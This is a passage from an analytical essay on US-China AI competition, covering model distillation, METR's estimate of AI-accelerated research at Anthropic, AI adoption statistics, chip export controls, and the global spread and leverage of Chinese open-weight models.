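He nevertheless thinks the steady lag points to copying, because independent innovation would be very unlikely to keep Chinese models a few months behind year after year. This is weak evidence, partly because Epoch's range of four to 14 months isn't especially steady. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) also suggests another explanation, which is that the gap in ability has changed little because the gap in computing power has too. Ideas also spread without distillation. Several other companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI releasing its first, o1.

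The same essay estimates that distillation might make a follower's computing power go several times as far. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, combined. If distillation made computing power go four times as far, a follower with a tenth of the leader's computing power would have the equivalent of two-fifths of it.

Copying also works less well when the student model is smaller. DeepSeek-R1 scored 79.8 per cent on AIME, a mathematics competition. A Qwen model with 32 billion parameters that was trained on R1's answers scored 72.6 per cent, while one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9 per cent. Learning from another model's answers is also usually not enough for a model to reason well on many kinds of task. It needs extensive trial and error of its own, so its developer has to build practice environments and pay for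 the computing.

A copier can therefore stay close to the leader but can't overtake it by copying alone. It needs access to a model before it can collect the model's answers, and then it has to train on them. That training might take three months, and the leader keeps improving in the meantime. Even perfect copying would leave the copier about one training run behind. To pass the leader it needs ideas of its own, although copying could help indirectly by leaving more of its budget for research.

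A follower that relies on distillation depends on the leader. American companies could slow such a rival by keeping their best models to themselves, but they would lose the income from selling those models. Distillation doesn't make the original model less capable, but the leader loses exclusivity, which matters most to a government that cares about relative gains.

### When AI speeds up the leader's research

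The best evidence on whether a lead can compound comes from a study of one company, Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR staff examined how much AI was speeding up research there, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

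The estimate rests partly on Anthropic's version of the ECI. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. When it included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR says the difference may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the speed-up, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do.

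METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current speed-up to AI, but thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders can check only some of this. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers". If so, part of its lead is knowledge that could help rivals who obtained it.

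METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had already crossed its early-warning threshold for automated research.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, argues that researchers must have sped up by far more than a factor of two (Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). Progress comes from both larger training runs and better methods, so if training runs keep growing at the same rate, better methods have to arrive perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, it has to speed up by the square of the speedup in methods. Allowing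 for uncertainty about the inputs, Cotra estimates four to nine times, which she raises to perhaps ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about 12.

Faster labour could produce better AI, which would speed up labour again. Cotra thinks this could compound very quickly. Her calculation also shows that it could slow down, because experiments need chips and the easiest ideas run out. The need for chips fits the racers' view that a follower with too few chips could not repeat the leader's acceleration.

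### A steady lag behind a faster leader

As the seven-month example in the second section showed, a lag can stay the same in months while the gap in capability grows. What happens next depends on whether the follower also speeds up. Suppose the leader scores 100 and has been gaining 10 points a month, and the follower is three months behind at 70. The leader then doubles its pace to 20 points a month. The follower might stay at 10 points a month, or it might double its own pace after three months.

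| Months after the leader speeds up | Leader's score | Follower's score | Lag | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 70 | 3 months | 30 |
| 3 | 160 | 100 | 3 months | 60 |
| 12, if the follower never speeds up | 340 | 190 | 7.5 months | 150 |
| 12, if the follower doubles its pace at month 3 | 340 | 280 | 3 months | 60 |

After three months the lag is still three months, but the capability gap has doubled from 30 points to 60. The follower hasn't sped up. Its lag has stayed the same only because it is still covering ground that the leader covered at the old pace. If the follower never speeds up, the lag grows by half a month every month from then on.

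The advantage isn't necessarily proportional to the number of points. An extra 30 points might make no difference to a company that wants a customer service chatbot, but they could matter a great deal if they allowed a model to do research without supervision.

Public models don't yet show the lag growing as it would if the follower never sped up. Kimi K3.1 Pro was about two months behind when it came out, more than a year after METR's faster period began in October 2025. If Anthropic's released models have improved twice as fast since then, the best follower has also sped up, whether through distillation, its own AI-assisted research or more chips.

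Such a short lag favours the countries that use AI well, at least in ordinary business. Many companies need more than three months to reorganise their work around a new model, so they lose little by starting with one that is three months old. A race to automate AI research depends more on the unreleased models each side uses internally, and release dates can't show how far apart those are.

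## Whether use at home becomes national strength

If a three-month-old model is good enough for most companies, the countries that use AI best at home should gain the most from it. America and China both build and deploy a lot of AI, although people who think a focus on deployment favours China often say that America builds it while China deploys it. Surveys of firms and workers in the two countries are hard to compare because their questions differ. There is little evidence so far that wide use has made either economy much more productive. Deployment also takes chips and memory, which the two countries can't share as they can share a published model.

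### What AI Plus counts

China's main policy for spreading AI, usually called AI Plus, dates from August 2025. China's State Council, in *Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025), told ministries and local governments to bring AI into six fields:

| Field | Examples from the policy |
|---|---|
| Science and technology | Scientific models and datasets, faster product development |
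| Industry | Factory design and production, farm machinery, finance, logistics |
| Consumption | AI phones, connected cars, home devices, digital assistants |
| People's livelihoods | Teaching, help with medical diagnosis, care of the elderly |
| Governance | City services, disaster prevention, public security |
| Global cooperation | Open-source technology, help for developing countries |

The policy sets a target of more than 70 per cent adoption of "new generation smart terminal devices and intelligent agents" by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The devices include connected cars, AI-powered phones and computers, robots, home appliances and wearables. These figures do not refer to the share of companies that use AI.

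The targets include no formula for calculating the rate. Suppose that 70 people in 100 own a phone with AI features and 20 of them use those features. The rate is 70 per cent if all owners count and 20 per cent if only users do. If all owners count, China could get much of the way to its target as people replace their old phones, even if no company changes how it works.

The State Council also promised public funding and procurement, sites for testing applications, and more tolerance of failed experiments. A related plan for industry, *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative* (translated by the Georgetown research centre CSET), calls for 1,000 "benchmark enterprises". Meeting that target would not show whether ordinary small firms take up the technology, which is Ding's question.

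By June 2026, more than 30 per cent of Chinese manufacturers above an official size threshold were using AI, according to People's Daily's *截至今年上半年我国生成式人工智能用户规模超7亿人* (2026). In *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人*, Wang (2026) reports for the state news agency Xinhua that 38.7 per cent of internet users had bought smart hardware online in the previous six months. The hardware figure is closer to what the targets seem to count, though someone who buys a smartwatch hasn't necessarily adopted AI. Neither figure shows how far China is from 70 per cent.

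The State Council calls AI "an international public good that benefits humanity", but it also wants China to get better at using AI for national security. Foreign governments can therefore find reasons both to cooperate and to worry in the same policy.

### The two loops

AI Plus would matter more if using AI also made Chinese AI better, which would encourage still more use. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, argues that this is happening in two ways.

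Open models create one feedback loop. A Chinese lab publishes a model, and other companies adapt it instead of paying to train one from scratch. ByteDance, for example, turned one of Alibaba's Qwen models into a small model that writes captions for videos. Labs also build on each other's improvements, and the better models attract more users.

The other loop operates in factories, warehouses and robots. A manufacturer installs an AI system, which collects data that isn't available on the internet. Developers use the data to improve the system so that the manufacturer can give it harder work. Luong's example is a factory in Guangdong where high-definition cameras feed an AI quality inspection system. The system cut the rate of equipment repairs by 20 per cent and saves the factory more than 1 million yuan (about $140,000) a year.

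Small models connect the open-model loop to the factory loop. A company can take an open model, train it further on pictures from its production line, and run it on modest hardware inside the factory, which then supplies data for the next version. Nvidia researchers whom Luong cites estimate that small models cost 10 to 30 times less than frontier models for such work. Luong therefore thinks that American chip controls, which mainly target frontier training, have little effect on the factory loop.

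An advantage could plausibly build up this way, but there is less evidence that it has. The Guangdong figures show that AI helped one factory, but not that data from the factory produced a better model or that other factories benefited from it. A company with useful production data has good reason to keep it from competitors.

Luong acknowledges several obstacles. China's data security law limits what apps such as WeChat and Alipay can share with other developers. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Z.ai, wrote in 2025 that China's high-quality data was "fragmented and scattered" and that this was a leading bottleneck. The government has responded with a national register of public data and accounting rules that let companies list data as an asset. The accounting rules give companies a reason to collect data, but not necessarily to share it.

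Some of the benefits also reach the United States. Airbnb uses Qwen in its customer service chatbots, and the Chinese robot makers AgiBot and Fourier have published training data that an American competitor could download. The open-model loop can therefore strengthen both countries. Private factory data is more exclusive, but it harms Americans only if it helps Chinese companies take sales from American ones.

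### Counting users

The best-documented American figures come from the Census Bureau. Every two weeks, it asks 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. Willison (2026) reports in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* that until November 2025 the question covered only AI used in "producing goods or services", but it now covers any business function. After the change, the measured rate jumped from about 10 per cent to about 18 per cent, as Tabarrok (2026) notes in *AI and Employment*, although businesses had not suddenly changed how they worked.

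Since 19 October 2026 the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a reminder that this used to be called AI. The bureau made the change because of Trump's order on terminology, and the new wording could affect the answers again. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) gives the latest rate as 25.0 per cent of establishments.

The rate is higher when surveys count workers. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that 18 per cent of American firms used AI around the end of 2025, but 32 per cent when weighted by employment, because large firms use it more. Allen's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (2026) reports another survey, from November 2025, in which about 41 per cent of individuals said they used generative AI for work. American adoption in roughly the same period could therefore be 18, 32 or 41 per cent, depending on the measure. Gallup's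 *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) gives a still higher figure because it includes employees who use AI only a few times a year.

Microsoft measures the public's use of AI the same way in both countries. Its *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product, and IT Home's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives a later figure for the United States. Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026) reports China's official count, from the China Internet Network Information Center. TechNode (2026) reports a separate count by the research firm QuestMobile that covers stand-alone AI apps but not AI that phone makers build into their devices.

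| Who | Latest figure | What counts as use | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US businesses | 25.0%, late 2026 | Any business function in the past two weeks | Census Bureau, in Lichtenberg |
| US employees | 53%, and 16% daily, third quarter of 2026 | Use at work at least a few times a year | Gallup |
| Larger Chinese manufacturers | Over 30%, June 2026 | Not specified | People's Daily |
| US public, 15–64 | 33.0%, second quarter of 2026 | A generative AI product during the quarter | Microsoft, in IT Home |
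| Chinese public, 15–64 | 16.4%, first quarter of 2026 | A generative AI product during the quarter | Microsoft |
| Chinese public | Over 50%, June 2026 | Generative AI, period not specified | Xinhua |
| Chinese app users | 499 million, May 2026 | A stand-alone AI app during the month | QuestMobile, in TechNode |

The figures for firms don't show which country is ahead, because the Chinese one covers only larger manufacturers and the American one covers businesses of every size in every sector. Willison found a rate of 40.7 per cent among American businesses with at least 250 employees, but that figure also covers all sectors, and the Chinese figure uses a different threshold for a large firm.

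Microsoft's figure of 16.4 per cent for the Chinese public is almost certainly too low. The official count in December 2025 was 602 million users, or 42.8 per cent (Xinhua's *China's internet user base hits 1.125 billion as AI adoption surges* (2026)), which implies a base of the whole population, about 1.4 billion people. Even if Microsoft's percentage applied to that same base, it would come to only about 230 million users, while the chatbot Doubao alone had 382 million monthly users in May 2026, by QuestMobile's count.

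Microsoft's method may explain the shortfall. Its estimates draw partly on data from more than a billion Windows devices, according to Campus Technology's *AI Adoption Is Surging, but Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). Microsoft adjusts for people who use other devices, but many Chinese users have AI apps on their phones. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age population using selected generative AI tools* (2026) warns that coverage is thin in parts of China and that the measure includes only selected websites and apps.

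The official Chinese figure might be too high, since it is an estimate and could include people who rarely use AI. QuestMobile's users opened the apps about 93 times a month but spent only 183 minutes on them, about two minutes each time. Still, 499 million people is more than the population of the United States, so China clearly has more AI users, and perhaps a larger share of its public uses AI too. These figures give some support to the idea that China deploys AI, but they are weak evidence of how much work AI does in Chinese companies.

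### Does use show up in output?

A country can have many AI users and gain little from them. Suppose half the workers in one country use AI and save 2 per cent of their working time, while a quarter of the workers in another use it and save 10 per cent. The first country saves 1 per cent of its total working time and the second 2.5 per cent. Output rises only if people use the saved time to produce something.

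The clearest economic effect of AI in the United States so far comes from building data centres. The economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that construction had raised US GDP by about 0.3 per cent, or 0.6 per cent including the accompanying stock market boom. He calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large".

The investment itself is much larger than 0.3 per cent of GDP. Lichtenberg reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that American investment in AI hardware is $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1 per cent of GDP. Imports help explain the difference, because a company that buys a $1 million server from Taiwan invests $1 million, but the server adds nothing to American production until someone uses it.

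Company profits also give reason for caution. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 per cent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, and the share had not risen. Profits could understate the benefit, because competition may force companies to pass savings on to customers.

Job figures are harder to interpret. Tabarrok reports that in a Census Bureau survey in the winter of 2025–26, 95.7 per cent of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment, 2.3 per cent reported an increase and 2.0 per cent a decrease. Goldman's economists find that, outside manufacturing, payrolls have grown more slowly in the industries that use AI most. If those industries produce as much as before with fewer workers, their productivity has risen. But weak demand can also reduce hiring, so we would need output figures to tell whether productivity has risen.

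Businesses' hopes for AI don't reliably predict its effects either. According to TechInformed, the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared what early adopters wanted from AI with what later happened in their industries and found no consistent match. Businesses have become better at the easier task of predicting whether they will use AI.

Programming is the occupation where output has most obviously changed. Microsoft found that developers around the world uploaded code to GitHub 78 per cent more often in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. American employment of software developers also rose by 8.5 per cent in 2025, which fits the idea that cheaper software makes companies want more of it. But uploads don't measure how useful the code is, because an upload to a program nobody needs counts as much as one to a program a hospital depends on.

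The published Chinese evidence is thinner, since official reports mostly count users, devices and computing capacity. Luong's factory in Guangdong is more informative because it has a measured result, but that result is small. If 10,000 factories each saved $140,000 a year, the total would be $1.4 billion, less than a hundredth of 1 per cent of China's annual output. A national gain would require far larger savings per factory or similar savings in a very large number of firms.

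For stronger proof, researchers would first have to track output per hour at companies before and after they adopt AI, and over the same period at similar companies that don't. Simply comparing users with non-users would mislead, because well-run companies tend to adopt new technology first. Researchers would then need to find gains across the industries that use AI heavily, as well as in those that make it. Ding found that America and Japan differed in how widely such gains spread across industries in the 1990s.

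Researchers would also need comparable figures from both countries to show that AI had changed the balance between them, and nobody has these yet. The weak results in 2026 mean that neither country can show an economic lead that comes from using AI. AI could still raise productivity later, since electrification took decades to do so.

### What only one country can use

Unlike a downloaded model, a chip busy serving customers in Shanghai can't serve others in Texas at the same time. Economists call such goods rivalrous. During a shortage, each chip one country gets is a chip the other goes without. Over several years, competition for chips eases because high demand gives chipmakers the money and the reason to expand production.

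Memory chips are scarce in the same way. Supply agreements and advance orders for AI take up about half of available memory capacity, according to the research firm IDC, cited in Android Authority's *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (December 2026). IDC expects smartphone shipments to fall by about 14 per cent in 2026. Some of the memory going to American and Chinese data centres would therefore otherwise have gone into phones, including the AI phones that are supposed to help China meet its AI Plus target.

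Electricity also limits deployment, but the two countries hardly compete for it, because the power used by a data centre in Inner Mongolia could never have supplied one in Virginia. Within each country, though, data centres compete with homes and factories for power.

A rough calculation shows when chips become the limit. Wang reports that China had 2,185 exaflops of AI computing capacity in June 2026, where an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second. A model needs about two calculations per token for each parameter it uses. Luong lists Moonshot's Kimi K2 as using 32 billion parameters for each token, so it needs about 64 billion calculations per token.

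Chips rarely reach their rated speed when they run language models, so assume that they manage a tenth of it. The capacity would then be:

(2,185 × 10¹⁸ × 0.1) ÷ (64 × 10⁹) ≈ 3.4 billion tokens a second

If an answer takes 1,000 tokens, that is 3.4 million answers a second, or about 420 a day for each of China's 700 million users. People who open an app three times a day, the average in QuestMobile's data, use far fewer.

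AI agents use far more. Assume that an agent writes 50 tokens a second all day, and that it may also have to read documents, code and its own earlier work:

| Model | Agents if they only write | Agents if they process 10 tokens of input for each one they write |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 (32 billion active parameters) | 68 million | 6 million |
| A MiniMax model (10 billion active parameters) | 219 million | 20 million |

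In the most demanding case, all the AI chips in China could run an agent for fewer than one in a hundred of the country's AI users, even if none were used to train new models. The real number could be several times higher or lower, because developers can reduce the work by storing the results of what an agent has already read, and because it's unclear which type of calculation the official total counts. But agents need so much more computing than chatbots that a country with plenty of chips for chatbots could still have too few for agents.

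Smaller models help, as Luong argues. In this example, switching from Kimi K2 to the MiniMax model lets the same chips do about three times as much work. A factory camera needs even less computing power. But work that only a larger model can do, such as long programming projects, will depend on large stocks of chips.

### Whether chip controls hold China back

The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China but can still license some, and Alperovitch wants those licenses to stop. China has put its first cluster of 100,000 domestic AI chips into use. The cluster's storage, networking and cooling equipment is also Chinese, according to Wang.

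People who think the controls slow deployment can point to the gap in computing power that Mahmood described and to a gap in spending. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's main cloud companies. Another estimate puts China's spending at $98 billion, which would still be less than a third of the American companies' total. Moonshot's trouble meeting demand for Kimi K3 also suggests that Chinese developers are short of chips.

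Controls are only part of the cause. Chinese companies also have less money to spend, and their customers are less willing to pay for software. Luong notes that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia offered to cut cloud companies' power bills by as much as half, but that data centres in those regions were running at only 20 to 30 per cent of capacity in 2025. This suggests that some of the computing power is in the wrong place, or that developers find the chips hard to use. More American chips would help only with the second problem.

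The opposing case is that controls push China to replace American technology sooner. Wang reports that Chinese AI computing capacity grew by 177 per cent in the year to June 2026, from about 790 exaflops to 2,185. Capacity grew faster than the number of app users, which rose by 85 per cent in the year to May, according to QuestMobile. Chinese developers have also become very good at making models efficient. Many of their models save computing power by activating only a small part of the network for each token.

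This shows that China has kept growing under the controls, but not that the controls caused the growth. The official total doesn't separate domestic chips from imported ones, and 100,000 Chinese chips may do much less work than 100,000 of Nvidia's. China was also trying to reduce its dependence on foreign technology long before the controls. In the early 2000s, its government paid for an operating system to replace Microsoft Windows. Efficient designs also spread beyond China, and leading American models now use the same approach, so the country with more chips can still run more AI.

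Controls could do both things at different times. Suppose that China would have 100 units of computing power with full access to American chips, and that this would grow by 20 per cent a year. Without access, it has only 60 units, but because Chinese chipmakers gain customers and experience, its capacity grows by 40 per cent a year:

| Year | With American chips | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 60 |
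| 2 | 144 | 118 |
| 3 | 173 | 165 |
| 4 | 207 | 230 |

In this example the controls hold China back for three years and leave it stronger from the fourth. Someone who expects automated AI research to decide the contest within three years would support the controls, while someone who expects diffusion to take decades probably would not. But if the controls raise Chinese chipmakers' growth only from 20 to 25 per cent, China doesn't catch up with where it would have been until the thirteenth year. The argument depends on how much the controls speed up that growth, which nobody has measured well.

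How restricting chip sales to China affects the United States depends on whether chips are scarce. If they are, an American data centre will probably buy the chip that a Chinese company couldn't, so American capacity rises as Chinese capacity falls. If chips are plentiful, the American buyer already has enough and the seller loses a customer. China then has less computing power and the United States has less income, which makes the restriction negative-sum unless Washington values China's loss for its own sake.

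## Whether foreign use of a country's open models gives it power

A published model, unlike a chip, can serve people in every country at once. Chinese developers now make most of the open-weight language models that people download, and some American politicians fear that this gives the Chinese government power over the users. That fear is justified only if a developer can still get something from users, or do something to them, once the weights are on the users' own machines.

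### How far Chinese models have spread

Most of the evidence comes from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models there from November 2023 to March 2026. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of the Chinese total.

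Two other measures moved the same way. Developers based 10 per cent of new adapted models on Chinese models in November 2023 and 70 per cent in February 2026. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models, Chinese models' share of the text that open models processed rose from 2.8 per cent to more than 70 per cent in 14 months.

In its spring report, Hugging Face (2026) put the Chinese share of downloads over the past year at 41 per cent, while Lambert and Brand's totals imply about 62 per cent for the year to March 2026. Hugging Face counts downloads across its whole site, including models from individuals and groups with no clear home country, which account for about half of all downloads. Lambert and Brand count only prominent models that generate text.

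Qwen's lead had grown by August. *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from the Chinese trade promotion body CCPIT, cites figures from Hugging Face's summer report. People had downloaded Qwen models from the site about 2.045 billion times in 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's.

### What downloads and derivatives measure

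Hugging Face records a download whenever a person or program requests a model's files. A programmer whose automatic tests fetch a small model 20 times a day adds 7,300 downloads a year, while a bank that fetches a large model once and serves a million customers with it adds one.

Lambert and Brand acknowledge both problems, but find the same trends in the other data on use. Automatic requests inflate the figures for small models most, and models with fewer than 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads Lambert and Brand tracked. The national totals also group downloads by the developer's country, not the user's. Hugging Face finds that people tend to use models from their own region, so some of Qwen's downloads probably come from China and aren't foreign use.

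A derivative is a model made by changing another one, usually by training it further on new data. Lambert and Brand count a derivative if its Hugging Face page names the parent model and it has more than five downloads. They exclude copies only repackaged to run on home computers. Their count can include a student's experiment but omits any version of Qwen that a company adapts and keeps private.

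Counts of Qwen derivatives therefore vary widely. Constellation Research quotes the figure from Hugging Face's summer report, and *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, gives the autumn figure. Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) gives Alibaba's own figure.

| Who counted | Date | Qwen derivatives |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, Qwen family | March 2026 | More than 113,000 |
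| Hugging Face, every model with a Qwen tag | March 2026 | More than 200,000 |
| Hugging Face, in Constellation Research | August 2026 | 151,448 |
| Alibaba, in Rai | August 2026 | More than 300,000 |
| Hugging Face, in 凤凰网科技 | November 2026 | More than 170,000 |

Alibaba's count in August was about twice Hugging Face's. A looser definition could explain much of the difference, since Hugging Face's count nearly doubled in March when it included every model with a Qwen tag. Alibaba may also count models on other sites, such as China's ModelScope.

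OpenRouter's figures are closer to economic use, because they measure how much text a model processes. But they cover a single marketplace and only the ten most-used open models each month, and they miss companies that run models on their own machines. They also don't measure what the work is worth, since a thousand words of customer support count the same as a thousand words of idle chat.

### Three American companies

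Better evidence about business use comes from an investigation by two committees of the US House of Representatives, whose Republican chairmen, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published the results on 20 November 2026. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees examined where Chinese open-weight models come from, how companies acquire them, and whether American businesses have to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

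Over seven months, the committees collected documents, written answers and internal evaluation records from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They also received classified briefings and consulted AI developers, security executives and academics. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) quotes the committees' description of the three companies as "illustrative, not exhaustive". The cases show what Chinese models can do inside a large company, but not how many companies use them.

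Airbnb runs customised Qwen models on servers in the United States. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Together they do about 120 million tasks a year. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than use, so if Airbnb downloaded each model once, its count would rise by only two.

DoorDash, the food delivery company, had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. It had used 25 Chinese model families at a computing cost of at least $5,000 each. The minimum total is therefore only $125,000, though the real total could be much higher. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the three companies' uses as customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, the last presumably by DoorDash.

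Anysphere sells a coding model, Composer 2, that is built on the Chinese model Kimi. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Composer 2's Chinese origin became public only when an independent developer recognised it.

### African developers

Many African developers have also turned to Chinese open-weight models. Munga thinks they are "choosing what China offers" rather than choosing China over America, and that they could change their minds if American companies offered something competitive.

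Sunflower's Ugandan developer switched from Qwen to Google's Gemma, another open-weight model that it could adapt and run in much the same way. However, one developer isn't representative of all of Africa, and the original Sunflower is still built on Qwen.

Rai reports that Alibaba also offers Qwen through its cloud platform to businesses in Southeast Asia and Africa. Unlike Airbnb, these customers depend on Alibaba's servers and prices.

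### The comparison with Huawei

The chairmen argue that the United States is repeating the mistake it made with the Chinese telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE. In their foreword, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security, they recall that another House committee warned in 2012 that the companies' equipment threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it.

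They expect AI models to be harder to remove than radios on a cell tower. A company can download, adapt and rename a model, then build it into a product without disclosing its origin. Cursor's customers could not tell from the name Composer 2 that they were using a Chinese model.

But a telecoms network needs spare parts and software updates from its supplier, whereas a downloaded model keeps working without its developer, who can't recall the weights. Users can also switch to a better model if they find one. DoorDash told the committees that one model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months to replace, but that it could move most other uses to another model almost immediately. DoorDash was under investigation and had reason to play down its dependence, but six months is still far less than the years it took to remove Huawei's equipment.

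If Beijing stopped supplying new models, a forgotten copy of Qwen inside an American product would keep working, and nobody would need to find it. Finding every copy would be urgent only if the model itself contained something harmful. The chairmen's point about hidden origins is therefore stronger as an argument about security than about dependence.

Some people in China hope other countries will come to depend on Chinese technology. The chairmen cite researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe a strategy of cheap technology exports and "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". Whether this would work depends on what the supplier can still control.

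### Revenue

Airbnb and DoorDash said they had no commercial agreements with Chinese developers and had paid them nothing. The committees infer from this that spending figures can understate how widely companies use Chinese models. The statements also imply that the developers earned nothing directly from Airbnb's and DoorDash's use of their models.

A rough estimate of the money involved assumes that each of Airbnb's 330,000 daily tasks produces 500 tokens, or 165 million tokens a day in total. 凤凰网科技 lists prices per million output tokens of $4.40 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, and $50 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Airbnb's output would cost about $265,000 a year with GLM-5.2 and $3 million with Claude Fable 5, not counting charges for the text the models read.

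An American developer could therefore lose more in sales than a Chinese developer would have earned if Airbnb had paid for its model. The $3 million is a high estimate of the loss, because Airbnb would probably choose a cheaper American model for routine support. Airbnb also still has to pay for computing power in the United States.

Free models can bring in money indirectly by attracting customers to the developer's paid services, such as Alibaba's cloud business or Moonshot's subscriptions. But the chairmen say that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and rely on state investment funds and subsidised computing. Chinese labs also pay American companies for training data. Bot Mutiny notes that the committees cite a Forbes report that American companies earn about $500 million a year from these sales.

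### Licence terms

A developer can use a downloadable model's licence to charge some of its users. Kimi K3's licence requires large companies that sell access to models to reach a separate agreement with Moonshot. The chairmen see terms like these as a sign that Chinese developers have begun to seek a return on the models they gave away earlier. Interconnects' *Artifacts Hub* lists GLM-5.3, which Zhipu released in September 2026, under its own licence, while other models released in the same days use the standard Apache licence.

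Because the licence requires an agreement, the developer can refuse. Beijing could in principle tell Moonshot not to deal with a particular American cloud company, which would then have to stop selling K3 or ignore the licence and risk a lawsuit. This gives China some leverage over large companies that resell models, but much less over a company like Airbnb, which uses models to run a rental business.

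New licence terms also apply mainly to new models. A company that has already downloaded a model under a permissive licence can keep using it even if the developer releases the next one on stricter terms. The stricter terms affect the company only if it wants to upgrade.

### Withheld future versions

China might gain more power by refusing to share its next models. *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported in July that officials had discussed export limits with companies including Alibaba and ByteDance. According to *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models* (Nusca, 2026), China's Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, which covered both open and closed models. Moonshot still published the weights of Kimi K3 later in July and K3.1 Pro in November.

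If China stopped releasing open models, foreign users would keep the ones they had, but those models would gradually fall behind. The harm would depend on the alternatives. The best American open-weight model is about three months behind the best Chinese one, so if American open models kept up their pace, they would match what users already had in about that time.

Users who couldn't wait could buy access to a closed American model. 凤凰网科技 reports a software engineering test in which GLM-5.3 solved 69 per cent of the tasks at an average cost of $3.99 each, while Claude Fable 5 solved 70 per cent at $13.41. A company with 100,000 such tasks a year would pay $942,000 more if it had to switch to Claude Fable 5. Apart from the expense of switching, that is roughly the most it could lose in a year if it were cut off from GLM-5.3. If it already had GLM-5.3's weights on its own servers, it would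 lose nothing until it needed a newer model.

The developer of a closed model can do more damage than the developer of an open one, because it can cut off the version a customer is using. Fortune (2026) reports that in June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to stop giving anyone outside the United States access to its frontier models. The ban was brief, but a foreign company that relied on those models had no copy to run in the meantime. Neil Shah of Counterpoint Research told Fortune that the ban was "a great move for China".

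A threat to withhold models also becomes less effective each time a country makes it, because foreign developers who expect to lose access to Chinese models have a reason to try American or European ones in advance. China would gain the most from such a threat if its models were far better than any other open ones and closed American models were too expensive or also unavailable.

### Censorship and bias

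The chairmen write that a company that adopts a model also adopts the "priorities, assumptions, and choices" of the people who trained it. Chinese developers work under censorship rules, so their models may avoid some political subjects or repeat the government's position on them. This behaviour remains when users run the weights on their own servers, and it carries over to derivatives unless someone trains it out.

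This could matter if schools or news services in many countries relied on the same few models, but it matters much less for tasks like summarising a complaint about a rental flat. Companies can also change a model's answers by training it further, but they first have to notice the problem, and an omitted fact is harder to notice than a refusal to answer.

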